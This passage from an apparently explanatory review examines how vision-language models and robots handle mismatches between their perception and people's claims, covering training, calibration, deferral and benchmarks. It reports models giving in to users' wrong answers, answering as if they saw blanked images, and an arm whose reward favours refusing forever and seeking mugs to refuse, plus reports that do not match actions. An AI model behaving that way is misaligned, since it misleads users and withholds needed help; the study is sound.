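Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *PENDULUM*, asked five models 2,003 questions about 751 images. They asked each question without a hint, with a correct hint and with a wrong one. For a picture of three footballers, for instance, the wrong hint mentioned two. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models.

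| Model | No hint | Correct hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 82% | 67% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 48% | 69% | 28% |

GPT-5 appeared to be the most robust, but the paper's results for it are inconsistent. Its accuracy was the same with wrong hints as without hints in every category, yet the paper also reports that 5% of its answers changed from right to wrong.

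The effect was strongest on puzzle images, where Qwen-VL-Max was right 43% of the time without a hint, 100% with a correct hint and 3% with a wrong one. It was almost always repeating the hint. This can help a model that perceives poorly. At these rates, hints would improve its accuracy as long as people were right more than 41% of the time, but a model that repeats every hint can't correct people's mistakes.

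In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) put more direct pressure on five newer models. They used 462 questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs of people, and for each model kept only those it first answered correctly. When the user simply stated a wrong answer along with the question, the models adopted it 58% of the time on average, compared with 24% when the claim stressed the user's confidence.

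Averaged over all five types of pressure, Grok 4.2 gave in less often when pressured after it had answered than when the claim came with the question (11% compared with 37%), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in more often (51% compared with 40%).

The researchers also took cases in which a model had given in to the user's claim, restored its original correct reasoning and let it answer again with the claim still in view. This recovered the correct answer in 79% of cases involving mathematical figures but only 31% of those involving pathology images. Restoring earlier reasoning may therefore do little to protect a judgement that depends mainly on how the model reads the image.

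The pathology results probably exaggerate the fault. Before any pressure, the models answered only 53% to 66% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, so many of their correct answers may have been guesses. Abandoning a guess when someone disagrees can be sensible. The study also never tested a user who was right, so a model that ignored every user would have scored perfectly.

#### Answering without an image

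Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, use the term "visual sycophancy" more narrowly, for behavior they tested without user pressure. They gave nine models 1,000 questions whose images had been replaced with black ones. In 28.1% of cases, the model's word probabilities showed that it had registered the black image and that the change affected its output, but it still answered as if it could see the original.

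Earlier versions of the paper put this figure at 75.9% because their test counted many explicit refusals as sycophancy. The latest version withdraws the claims that this failure dominates and that models no longer refuse. The models refused in 47.8% of cases. The failure rate ranged from 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 71.8% for Pixtral-12B.

Hong and Quan tried twice to fix the problem in one model through training, and failed both times. In one attempt, they trained it to prefer answers it had given with the image over answers it had given without. Afterward it invented answers to black images 99.7% of the time, up from 45.8%. In the other, they trained it on examples of successful reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 10.7 percentage points as it became too cautious on some questions. Both attempts changed which answers the model preferred without improving how it used the image.

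#### Judging the image separately

A system can also protect its perception from a user's objections without further training. Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, tested a method in which the model judges the image again without seeing the user's objection. They found that models gave in substantially less often. They asked whether a pictured act was morally wrong, so the result may not carry over to questions about what is present in a scene.

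A robot should not treat the second judgement as final, because the user may know something the camera can't show. It would be better for the robot to keep its own reading of the image separate from the user's view until it combines them with Bayes' rule. If the user's words have already influenced that reading, the calculation counts the user's view twice.

### Building the training scenes

A better training set includes mismatches where the machine is right, where the human is right, where both are wrong, and where the evidence is unclear. The kitchen arm could learn from all four kinds.

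| Who is right | The user thinks | The sensor indicates | True state | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | The mug is cold | 70 degrees | 70 degrees | Warn her and offer the glass |
| Human | The mug is cold, because she just added cold water | 70 degrees, from an old reading | 20 degrees | Measure again, then bring the mug |
| Neither | The mug is empty | Cold water | Hot water | Check with another sensor before moving it |
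| Unclear | The mug is cold | Readings that jump between 20 and 70 degrees | Hot in some scenes, cold in others | Hold still and measure again |

The training software should score each response against the true state, whatever the user or the sensor indicated. This is easy in a simulator, where the designer sets conditions such as the temperature. For recordings of real events, someone has to establish the truth afterwards, preferably with evidence that neither the user nor the system had at the time.

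When the evidence in a scene is unclear, the training data must include versions of the scene in which each possible explanation is true. If jumping sensor readings always came from a hot mug in training, the robot arm would learn to treat them as proof of heat.

The score also needs to include the harm done by delay and needless refusal. Otherwise, a robot arm can measure forever to avoid every mistake, or refuse every disputed request, without lowering its score.

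#### Matching the training mix to real life

Training needs many examples of each kind of mismatch, including kinds that rarely occur in real life. Overrepresenting rare kinds can distort the machine's decisions. Suppose hazards are real in half of the training scenes but in only 5% of actual disputes at home. With the earlier example losses (100 for an unprevented hazard, 5 for a needless override and 1 for a flag), the average losses would be as follows.

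| Response | In training (50% real) | At home (5% real) |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 50 | 5 |
| Flag | 11 | 2 |
| Override | 2.5 | 4.75 |

A machine that learned from this training mix might override too often at home, where flagging is the better response.

Developers can correct for this by adjusting the machine's probabilities before it chooses a response. They multiply the machine's estimated odds of a hazard by the odds of a hazard in real disputes, then divide by the odds in training. Suppose hazards are present in 5% of real disputes and 50% of training examples. A probability of 70% means odds of 2.33, which become 2.33 × (5/95) ÷ (50/50) = 0.12, or a probability of about 11%. The machine should then flag instead of override. The correction works only if the developer knows how often hazards occur in real disputes, and if the hazards in training produce the same kind of evidence as real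 ones.

### Calibrating confidence

The choice of response depends on a probability, so training should reward honest probabilities. One way is to penalise the machine by

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability of a hazard and *y* is 1 if there was a hazard and 0 if there wasn't. Suppose hazards are real in 70% of cases with similar evidence. A machine that states 100% every time has an average penalty of 0.30, while one that states 70% has an average penalty of 0.21. No other number does better than 70%, so the machine gains nothing by exaggerating.

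A network can still be overconfident after this training. A common repair uses a separate set of scenes to find a single number, *T*, that scales the confidence down:

*p*_new = σ(*z* / *T*)

Here *z* is the natural logarithm of the odds. If the machine's probability is 99%, *z* is 4.6. Setting *T* to 2 halves this to 2.3, which gives a probability of 91%.

One value of *T* can't correct a system that is overconfident in rain and underconfident in good weather, so developers would need a separate value for each condition.

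Confidence scores can be useful even when they are imperfect. Hong and Quan scored each answer by how strongly the model had reacted to the missing image, and kept only the highest-scoring half. This raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on average. It did not help Pixtral-12B, the model that most often gave confident answers to black images, so such scores may be least useful for models that often make this error.

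### Learning to defer

A calibrated machine can still hand over decisions to the wrong person or at the wrong time. Learning to defer is a training method that teaches a machine when to decide by itself and when to hand the decision to a human. ("Defer" has a slightly different meaning here, since the human may not have expressed a view yet.) For each scene, the machine produces both an answer and a choice about whether to hand over. Its loss is

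*L* = (1 − *d*) × ℓ(*m*, *y*) + *d* × [ℓ(*h*, *y*) + *c*]

Here *d* is 1 if the machine hands the decision to the human and 0 if it doesn't. The machine's answer is *m*, the human's is *h* and the truth is *y*. The function ℓ measures how bad an answer is, and *c* is the penalty for taking the human's time. The loss counts the machine's error when it decides for itself, and the human's error plus *c* when it hands over.

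Suppose any mistake carries a loss of 1, interrupting the driver carries a loss of 0.05, and the car is 80% sure. If the car decides by itself, its expected loss is 0.20. Handing the decision to an attentive driver who would be right 90% of the time lowers the expected loss to 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. If the driver is looking at a phone and would be right only 70% of the time, handing over has an expected loss of 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, so the car should decide. A simpler rule, such as handing over whenever confidence falls below 85%, would give the decision to both drivers.

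The machine can learn this difference only if the training data includes people's answers about the same scenes and some sign of how attentive they were. Because *d* is either 0 or 1, a small change to the network usually leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't show which way to adjust the network. Developers therefore treat *d* as a probability during training.

The basic formula offers only two choices and often treats all mistakes as equal. For perceptual mismatches, a more general version is

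*L* = Σ π(*a* | *x*) × *C*(*a*, *y*)

The sum runs over the possible responses *a*: defer, flag, explain, override or a fallback action. The evidence *x* includes sensor readings, what the person has said and where they are looking. π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the machine chooses response *a*, and *C*(*a*, *y*) is the penalty for that response when the truth is *y*.

The main weakness is that the system learns about the people in its training data. As drivers get used to a reliable car, they may watch the road less, so a rule that was right in the first month may hand control to the driver too often a year later. Developers would have to keep measuring how often people are right and retrain the system when that changes.

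### Teaching a robot to reject false premises

A false premise is something an instruction wrongly assumes about the scene, such as that there is a mug to pick up. Many robots have no way to respond to one. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot movements, so one trained only on feasible instructions will move even when there is nothing to reach for.

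In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) taught such a model to reply in words as well. They used nine simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and closing a jar, with 800 training examples for each. Some instructions named a plausible object that was absent. Asked to close a blue safe when only a jar was present, the robot learned to reply that it saw no safe and to ask whether the person meant the jar. Other instructions were absurd, such as one to open the top elephant, and the robot learned to say that it couldn't find one and to stop.

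The researchers tested 25 scenes for each task.

| | New model | Same kind of model without false-premise training |
|---|---|---|
| Detected plausible false premises | 100% | 0% |
| Detected absurd false premises | 96% | 0% |
| Completed feasible tasks | 43% | 39% |

The new model rejected false premises without becoming clearly worse at ordinary tasks. (The 96% is the average of the paper's results by task. Its text gives 97.8%, which matches the average over both kinds of false premise, and the abstract in the conference proceedings reports a much smaller improvement in detection.)

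The paper's overall success score gives equal weight to rejecting false premises and completing feasible tasks. On the jar task, the robot scored 50% by rejecting every false premise, even though it never closed the jar and so would be of little use to a user.

The absurd instructions were also easy to reject without checking the scene. No feasible instruction in these tasks mentions an elephant, so a model could learn to reject any instruction containing that word. A harder test would use the same instruction in two scenes, one with the named object and one without.

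For perceptual mismatches, the largest gap in the training is that the person was always wrong. No scenes included a named object that was present but hard for the model to detect. A robot trained only on the person's errors may learn to treat an instruction as wrong whenever it conflicts with the camera image. Questions such as "Do you mean jar?" give the person a chance to object, but the model did not learn how to handle the objection. Hsieh and colleagues also worked entirely in simulation with short instructions, and they note that the model's performance on real robots is untested. The next section covers broader tests of such conflicts, including *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026).

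A model that learns to reject one kind of error may not learn to reject another. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a model trained on false questions about valid images. The model did not learn to decline valid questions about invalid images, and its error rate on these rose from 45% to 74%. This was a single training run, but it suggests that a robot able to report a missing mug might still describe the counter confidently when something covers its lens.

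### Searching before answering "not found"

Hsieh and colleagues' robot could judge an instruction from a single camera view, but a robot that moves around a building often can't, because an object may be behind the door or in another part of the room.

In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in scanned models of real buildings. They started with instructions to find an object in a particular room. A language model then rewrote each instruction to name a plausible object that wasn't there, and an object detector checked every view of the room to confirm that it was absent. People checked 5% of the pairs by hand and found errors in fewer than 2% of those. Half of the instructions in the final test were feasible.

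When an existing navigation system was given a "not found" action and trained to imitate example searches, it learned to give up too early. One likely reason is that there are many reasonable ways to search a room, and the examples didn't mark when a search was complete. Once the system drifted from the routes in its training data, it had little to help it decide when to stop.

In Su and colleagues' remedy, one network learns only to reach the right room. A language model then directs the search, using descriptions of each view, an object detector and an estimate of how much open floor lies in each direction. The model may answer "not found" only when it has gathered enough evidence or has run out of places or time to search.

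| | "Not found" action added | Two-stage system |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the right room | 53.8% | 58.6% |
| Reached the room and gave the right answer | 33.8% | 37.6% |
| Share of the room's objects seen | 69.5% | 82.1% |
| Overall score out of 100 | 4.2 | 6.1 |

For each attempt that reaches the right room and the right answer, the overall score is

*C* × min(ℓ / *p*, *p* / ℓ)

where *C* is the share of the room's objects that the robot saw, ℓ is the length of a reference search and *p* is the length of the robot's own search. All other attempts score zero. A robot that sees 80% of the objects on a search half as long as the reference scores 0.4, so it gains little by guessing early. A search twice as long as the reference incurs the same penalty. This is why a version with a stronger language model gave more right answers (41.4%) but had a lower overall score (5.6), as it searched for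 much longer.

The two-stage system is better, but it still fails in most attempts. When it wrongly answered "not found", the main cause was never reaching the right room (56% of cases), followed by trouble recognising the object (31%) and poor searching (13%). The user may then know where the plate is while the robot reports that it doesn't exist. It would be more useful for the robot to report which room it thinks it searched and how much of it, so that the user could correct either point.

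#### How much searching is enough

Su and colleagues cite a psychology experiment in which people misremembered an object's location about once in seven trials. This gives a rough starting point for deciding when to stop. If a user says that the plate is in the kitchen, the initial odds that they are right are 6 to 1. Suppose the robot always recognises a plate that is in view, and the plate could be anywhere in the kitchen with equal probability. After it has searched a share *s* of the room without success, the odds fall to

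6 × (1 − *s*)

| Share of the room searched | Chance the plate is there, if users are right 6 times in 7 | Chance, if half of all instructions are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86% | 50% |
| 70% | 64% | 23% |
| 82% | 52% | 15% |
| 95% | 23% | 5% |

Even after the robot has searched 82% of the kitchen without finding the plate, the user is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A robot trained on a set in which half the instructions were false would treat the same search as strong evidence that the plate isn't there. Developers would again have to correct for the balanced mix, which makes training easier, before the robot entered a home.

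### Reinforcement learning in simulation

A system that only imitates examples can't learn much from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually learns to favour actions that lead to a higher total reward. Simulation suits this method because a robot arm can spill hot tea on a simulated user thousands of times without hurting anyone.

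A poorly chosen reward can train the arm to keep refusing instead of helping. Suppose the arm gains 1 point each time it refuses to hand over a hot mug, the user keeps asking, and each step counts for 10% less than the one before. Refusing forever then earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. Refusing once and bringing the glass earns only 1, because the user gets a drink and stops asking. Endless refusal therefore earns more reward, as in the safety trap described earlier. The same reward could also lead the arm to reach for hot mugs so that it can refuse to hand them over.

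A better reward function is based on what happens to the user. For example, a burn could count for −100, a delivered drink +10 and each step of waiting −1.

| What the arm does | Reward for prevented harm only | Reward for outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses forever | 10 | −10 |
| Refuses once, then brings the glass | 1 | 8 |
| Hands over the hot mug | 0 | −90 |

The second reward makes bringing the glass the best choice. It also lets the arm hand over the mug when the risk of a burn is small. If *p* is the probability that the mug is hot enough to burn her, handing it over is worth 10 − 100*p* on average, which is more than 8 when *p* is below 2%.

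The penalty for delay can also be too large. If each step of waiting were worth −20, bringing the glass would be worth −11, and the arm would get a higher expected reward by handing her a mug with a 20% chance of burning her. Developers should therefore check which actions the rewards favor in a few simple cases before training.

A simulator should also make its sensors fail about as often as real ones do, sometimes in scenes where the simulated person is mistaken too. If the sensors never fail, the machine will learn to trust its perception completely and will have no reason to respond when someone says it is wrong.

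The simulated person's behavior matters just as much. If that person always gives in after one refusal, the arm gets no practice with users who insist. If the person objects only when the arm is wrong, the arm will learn that every objection is correct. Real users sometimes object when the arm is right or stay silent when it is wrong, and some will steer it away without explaining why. Developers could base simulated people on recordings of real disagreements, including those in which the person was wrong.

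## Testing how a system handles mismatches

A system can pass many tests by following one crude rule, such as always doing what the person wants. A useful test therefore needs the same mix of mismatches as good training data. It should also vary how much time the machine and the human have.

### A test plan

Each cell below describes a scene and a good response to it.

| Who is right | About a second | Several seconds | No time limit |
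|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | The driver accelerates towards a cyclist behind a hedge. The car brakes. | The driver steers towards a closed lane. The car slows and warns of roadworks. | The user thinks a 90-degree pan is cold. The arm reports the reading and measures again. |
| Human | The driver brakes for a pedestrian the car has missed. The car lets them. | The driver steers around debris the car hasn't detected. The car follows and slows. | The user asks for a clear glass that the camera can't pick out. The arm looks from another angle, then accepts the user's word. |
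| Neither | The driver sees a plastic bag and the car registers a shadow, but it is a concrete block. The car slows because the two views conflict. | The driver thinks the left lane is closed and the car's map shows the right one closed, but both are. The car slows until it detects the cones. | The user thinks a jar holds sugar and the arm reads the label as flour, but it holds salt. The arm asks the user to check. |
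| Unclear | Radar detects something in fog that the driver can't see. The car slows. | Two sensors disagree about whether a lane is free. The car stays in its own lane and tells the driver. | A label is too worn to read. The arm holds the box up to the user. |

The testers know the truth even in the unclear scenes, but the evidence available at the time isn't enough to determine it. In those scenes, they should give credit for caution and none for a lucky guess. The plan also needs ordinary scenes without a mismatch, because otherwise a system could flag mismatches constantly without lowering its score.

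Pairs of scenes that differ in only one detail help testers isolate the cause of a system's response. *CARD* (2026), a test of vision-language models, builds each scenario in two layouts. In one, a character operating a lever is close enough to a gate to see it, and in the other the character is too far away. An automatic check confirms that the layouts are otherwise identical. A carmaker could do the same by running a junction scene with and without the hedge.

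### Why both sides need a score

A system that always defers to the human handles 100% of scenes correctly when the human is right and 0% when the machine is right. Its overall score is therefore the share of test scenes in which the human is right.

*SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) tested how a system handles mismatches between a car and a scripted driver in a simulator. A vision-language model compared the driver's plan with the car's, then chose one or combined them. The researchers set how often the driver's plan was correct, meaning it avoided a collision and let the car finish its route. The table shows how often each method made the right choice.

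| Driver's plan was correct | Always follow the driver | Fixed rules | SAFe-Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 75% | 59% | 100% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 59% | 93% |
| 25% of the time | 25% | 62% | 90% |

SAFe-Copilot never rejected a correct plan, but neither did the rule of always following the driver, so a test with only correct drivers could not have distinguished them. The figures reported in the middle row are consistent with 30 trials in which SAFe-Copilot accepted two of 15 wrong plans. That would mean it wrongly deferred to the driver on 13% of the wrong plans, which is easy to miss when overall accuracy is 93%.

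The researchers also surveyed 38 people, who agreed with the system's choices 92% of the time. These people saw the same three camera frames and written description as the model, so they would probably have missed whatever the camera missed.

Some larger tests include only instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave 6,069 such instructions to models that plan robots' actions. One example was to turn off a monitor that is already off. The best model declined 39%. On a sample of 1,000, a prompt that allowed declining and gave examples raised one robotics model's rate from 18% to 94%. But a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%, and the test doesn't measure how many sensible instructions the prompted models would refuse.

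The labels are also uncertain. Another AI model listed the objects in each picture, so if it overlooked a mug, the test would penalise a robot for finding it. Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can carry over into the test. They also count it as a failure when a robot plans to search for a missing note and then pick it up, although searching is often the best response when the person may be right.

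### What to measure

| Measure | What counts | Share of which trials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deference | The machine acts on the human's mistaken view | Those in which only the machine is right |
| Wrong override | The machine acts against a human who is right | Those in which only the human is right |
| Missed flag | The machine stays silent about a mismatch that matters | Those with such a mismatch |
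| Needless flag | The machine interrupts over nothing, or over something the human already knows | Those that need no flag |
| Time to resolution | Time from the start of the mismatch until the two agree or the risk has passed | Those with a mismatch |
| Harm | Injury, damage, or help that the person needed and didn't get | All |

The separate denominators matter because if testers divided wrong deferences by all trials, adding easy scenes would make the system look safer. Testers should also report how many trials the system never resolved. These trials have no resolution time, and leaving them out of the average would make a system that often gets stuck look quick.

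Counting errors also gives a cold cup of tea the same weight as a burn. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) calls for safety metrics that separate failures by severity. The harm score should include needless overrides even when nobody gets hurt. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) warns that frequent overriding can erode people's sense of control and lead to learned helplessness, in which they stop trying.

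### Failed persistence

A robot that can't speak is harder to score. Most vision-language-action models produce only movement, so testers have to infer a refusal from what the arm does. If someone asks for a mug that isn't there and the robot brings nothing, it may have stopped because there was no mug, or it may have reached for a different object and dropped it.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* calls the second pattern "failed persistence": the robot fails the task while still pursuing it. The benchmark starts with 40 tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and introduces four kinds of conflict:

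- the instruction contradicts itself
- the instruction names an object that is absent
- the instruction relies on a false spatial relation, such as a bowl "left of the plate" when it is on the right
- the action is physically impossible

The researchers inspected all 1,413 conflicts by hand. They ran each conflict with and without a prompt to check the task's premises, for a total of 2,826 conflict tasks. Eight models each attempted every task from five starting states, for 14,130 conflict runs per model. The researchers paired each conflict run with a normal run, in which the same model received a valid instruction in the same starting state.

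The normal run in each pair shows whether the robot can do the task at all. If the robot drops the bowl in both runs, its failures don't show how it responds to a conflict. The researchers therefore analysed a failure only if the robot had succeeded in the paired normal run.

#### Measuring pursuit

They then compared the movements in each pair. The approach score is the distance the gripper moved closer to the original object in the conflict run, divided by the distance it moved closer in the normal run. If the gripper got 30 centimetres closer in the normal run and 24 centimetres closer in the conflict run, the score is 80%. The maximum is 100%.

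Trajectory similarity is

exp(−*d* / 10 cm)

where *d* is the average distance between the two paths after software has matched up their points. Identical paths score 100%, paths 5 centimetres apart score 61%, and paths 10 centimetres apart score 37%. The researchers calculated this for whole runs and for the first 20 actions alone.

The last measure is how much smaller the robot's movements were than in the normal run. A robot that held still would score close to 100%.

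#### Results

The first two columns of figures cover all runs without the extra prompt. The other three cover only the conflict runs that failed after a successful normal run.

| Model | Success, valid instruction | Original task completed despite conflict | Approach in failed runs | Early path similarity in failed runs | Reduction in movement in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 79% | 23% | 69% | 76% | 37% |
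| OpenVLA-OFT | 98% | 71% | 64% | 69% | 19% |
| π0 | 93% | 58% | 69% | 74% | 13% |
| π0-FAST | 83% | 45% | 74% | 85% | 18% |
| π0.5 | 95% | 77% | 59% | 65% | 19% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92% | 63% | 68% | 75% | 20% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99% | 69% | 67% | 73% | 32% |
| UniVLA | 84% | 60% | 70% | 81% | 20% |

Six of the eight models still completed the original task in more than half of the conflict runs. OpenVLA seems the most responsive by completion rate, which fell from 79% to 23%. But much of that drop was probably due to clumsiness rather than caution, because its gripper still made 77% of the normal approach over all its conflict runs.

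The averages in the last three columns mix different behaviours. For every model, the gripper made about 90% or more of its normal approach in at least a quarter of the failed runs, while in other failed runs it went elsewhere. Some early similarity is also unavoidable because both runs start from the same position.

Approaching the object isn't always a mistake. A robot that moves closer to look behind a cereal box could get the same approach score as one that is about to grab something, so a test of perceptual mismatches should also record whether the gripper closes.

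Two of the four kinds of conflict concern what is in the scene. On average, the models completed the original task 64% of the time when the instruction named an absent object, and 51% when it relied on a false spatial relation. In a kitchen, a robot that behaves this way might bring the usual cup when someone asks for one that isn't there. The person may be happy with it, but the robot has given no sign of the substitution.

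Telling the models to check an instruction's premises had a weak and uneven effect. Four of the eight approached the original object less, and four reduced their movements more, but no model improved on all four measures of movement. π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often when the instruction conflicted with the scene, but its success with valid instructions fell by 38.8 points, so the prompt mostly disrupted the model.

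The planning models in Yeke and colleagues' study responded much more strongly to prompts, probably because they answer in words and can decline.

### Robots that reach for absent objects

Memorisation is one cause of failed persistence. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard LIBERO test repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes to the objects' starting positions, so models that succeed on it more than 90% of the time may be replaying learned movements.

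The researchers varied a task in which a robot was told to "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, it grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it picked up the dressing anyway. The paper gives these as examples and doesn't report how often each mistake happened.

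Zhou and colleagues also measured what happens when objects move. OpenVLA and π0 always failed once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. The models often performed better when instructions were reworded or objects had a different colour. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of this better performance to memorisation as well, since a robot that ignores the instruction will also pass a test that rewords it.

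### Instructions that lead to familiar places

A robot that reaches to the wrong place may have failed to locate the object, or it may have located it and reached elsewhere. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tried to distinguish these failures in six models. The researchers either moved the requested object or left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it.

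When asked for a different object, three models still went to the place for the scene's original task. Three other models, the π models, mostly followed the instruction but went to where the requested object had stood during training, which was the wrong place.

The researchers also measured attention in π0.5, meaning which parts of the image the model draws on when it processes a word. After they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from its name to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. But across their tests, the arm still usually went to the old position.

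An instruction can affect this model's movement by two routes. It can change how the model processes the image, which then guides the arm, or it can affect the arm directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn over 200 runs with moved objects.

| | Runs in which the arm reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Neither route blocked | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

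So the model was using what it had located, but the direct route often pulled the arm back to the familiar place. When objects were in their usual positions, the arm reached them in 199 of 200 runs even with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in that case, so ordinary tests don't reveal the conflict.

The researchers used this to correct the movement without retraining:

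*v*_new = *v* + 5*v*_image − *v*_direct

Here *v* is the model's normal movement, and *v*_image and *v*_direct are the changes each route makes to it. On one set of tasks with moved objects, the correction raised the success rate from 17% to 41%. Success on the original tasks fell from 97% to 95%. The correction did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, because the model couldn't reliably match that name to the object.

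#### Comparing reports with actions

A robot's report of what it sees may therefore have little to do with its next movement. The arm in the kitchen might correctly tell the woman that the mug is by the sink and then reach for the shelf. Or it might say that there is no mug and then close its gripper where the mug usually stands. Sinha and colleagues call this gap between a robot's reasoning and its behaviour "reasoning–action misalignment".

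Attention is only indirect evidence of what a model can report, so the attention study doesn't show that π0.5 could have reported the bottle's position. To test this directly, researchers could move an object, ask the robot where it is, and compare the answer with where the gripper first closes.

| | Arm goes to the object | Arm goes to the usual place |
|---|---|---|
| Correct report | The robot has passed | The person relies on a report that doesn't guide the arm |
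| Wrong report | The task succeeds, but the person may "correct" their own accurate view | The person can hear the mistake and correct it |

The top right cell is the most worrying for shared control, because the person has no reason to intervene until the arm moves. Testers should also correct a wrong report and check whether the arm then changes course. They should leave the question out of some trials, in case asking it changes how the robot behaves.

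### Staging mismatches with people

Simulated users can't show whether a real person notices a flag or believes it. Testers can create mismatches for real people in several ways.

The simplest way to create a mismatch is to hide an object from one party, for example by placing it behind a box that blocks the camera's view but not the person's. Some materials cause machine errors without any tampering, so a tester can use an ordinary drinking glass to create a scene in which the human is right. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, reports that depth cameras perform poorly on transparent objects. In one case, software that repaired the depth data raised a two-fingered gripper's success with such objects from 12% to 72%.

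Testers can also alter the sensor data by deleting an object from the machine's record or freezing a temperature reading. In a driving simulator, they can do this at the same moment for every driver without putting anyone in danger, as Wang and colleagues did with their silent failures.

Testers can script either the robot or the human to be wrong. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), 80 students and a robot dog searched for hidden cubes with symbols that would help the students decipher a code. The researchers scripted the dog to find useful cubes for some students and to find nothing or bring irrelevant cubes for others. To test the robot instead, testers can have an actor play a user who insists that a hot pan is cold.

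Each participant should encounter only a few mismatches and shouldn't be able to predict whether they or the robot will be right. Someone who has just caught the robot making three errors will watch it far more closely than a user at home would.

#### Consent and safety

Staged errors usually require some concealment. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025), the researchers programmed failures into a robot's picking, carrying and placing without telling participants. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) did not tell participants whether the robot was autonomous or remotely controlled, then asked them to guess. Thirteen thought it was autonomous, three thought it was remotely controlled and four were unsure.

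Researchers can tell participants that a person is playing the robot, but this changes what the test can measure. *Designing for Difference* (2025) told participants that the "robot" was a person in a full-body suit. That suits a study of people's opinions about videos, but it couldn't show how quickly someone takes the wheel from a machine they believe is real.

A reasonable compromise is to tell participants beforehand that some readings or messages may be wrong, without saying which. Afterwards, the testers should explain what they staged and let participants withdraw their data. The warning will make participants somewhat more alert, so the results may be better than they would be in daily use.

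Testers should also make sure a false reading can't hurt anyone. They can report a lukewarm mug as hot, but never a hot one as cold. To test what happens when the person wrongly thinks a mug is cool, they can use one at 35°C and count any contact as a burn. People who depend on an assistive arm need extra care, because a staged failure could make them afraid of the arm they use every day. Running the test on a separate arm in a laboratory would reduce that risk.

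### From the simulator to the field

Sinha and colleagues observe that testing safety in the real world is dangerous, slow and expensive. Simulators avoid these problems, but they get friction, lighting and people's reactions partly wrong.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine many simulated trials with a few real ones. They repeat a random selection of the simulated scenes on the real robot and use the difference to correct the rest:

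estimate = average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) in the paired scenes

Suppose a system wrongly defers in 4% of 1,000 simulated trials. Testers then repeat 100 of those scenes in the real world, where the system wrongly defers in 7% of them, compared with 3% in simulation. Adding this difference of 4 percentage points to the original 4% gives a corrected estimate of 8%.

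In tests of robot arms, the method needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials to get a similarly precise result. It didn't help when the simulator predicted the real results too poorly.

The method can miss rare errors. If a real error happens in 1% of scenes, 50 paired trials will miss it about 60% of the time, and the correction won't include it. People are also harder to pair than objects, because a driver surprised by a pedestrian in the first trial will expect the same pedestrian in the second.

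### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system makes no wrong deferences in *n* independent trials. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for medical trials in which nobody suffers a particular side effect. With 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/*n*, which gives 1% here.

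The bound rises if the system makes mistakes. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the general formula and proposes approving a system only if the bound is no higher than a limit chosen for the system's intended use.

| Wrong deferences in 300 trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, a system needs 299 trials without an error, or 473 with one. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 trials without an error.

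A trial counts towards *n* only if it could reveal the error. A system can wrongly defer to a human only when the human is wrong and the system is right. If that applies to a quarter of 300 trials, *n* is 75 and the bound is 3.9%. Running 300 trials in each of the test plan's 12 cells would take 3,600 trials.

The trials must also be independent. Ten trials with each of 30 drivers give less information than one trial with each of 300, because a driver who ignores one flag may well ignore the next. If results from the same driver have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 trials with 30 drivers give about as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 107 independent trials, and the bound is about 2.8%.

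Finally, testers need a way to detect the system's errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing medical evidence, advises that when a study records no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. Similarly, if the testers' cameras miss the same pedestrians as a self-driving car, a record of no errors is weak evidence that the car detects pedestrians reliably.

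### Monitoring after release

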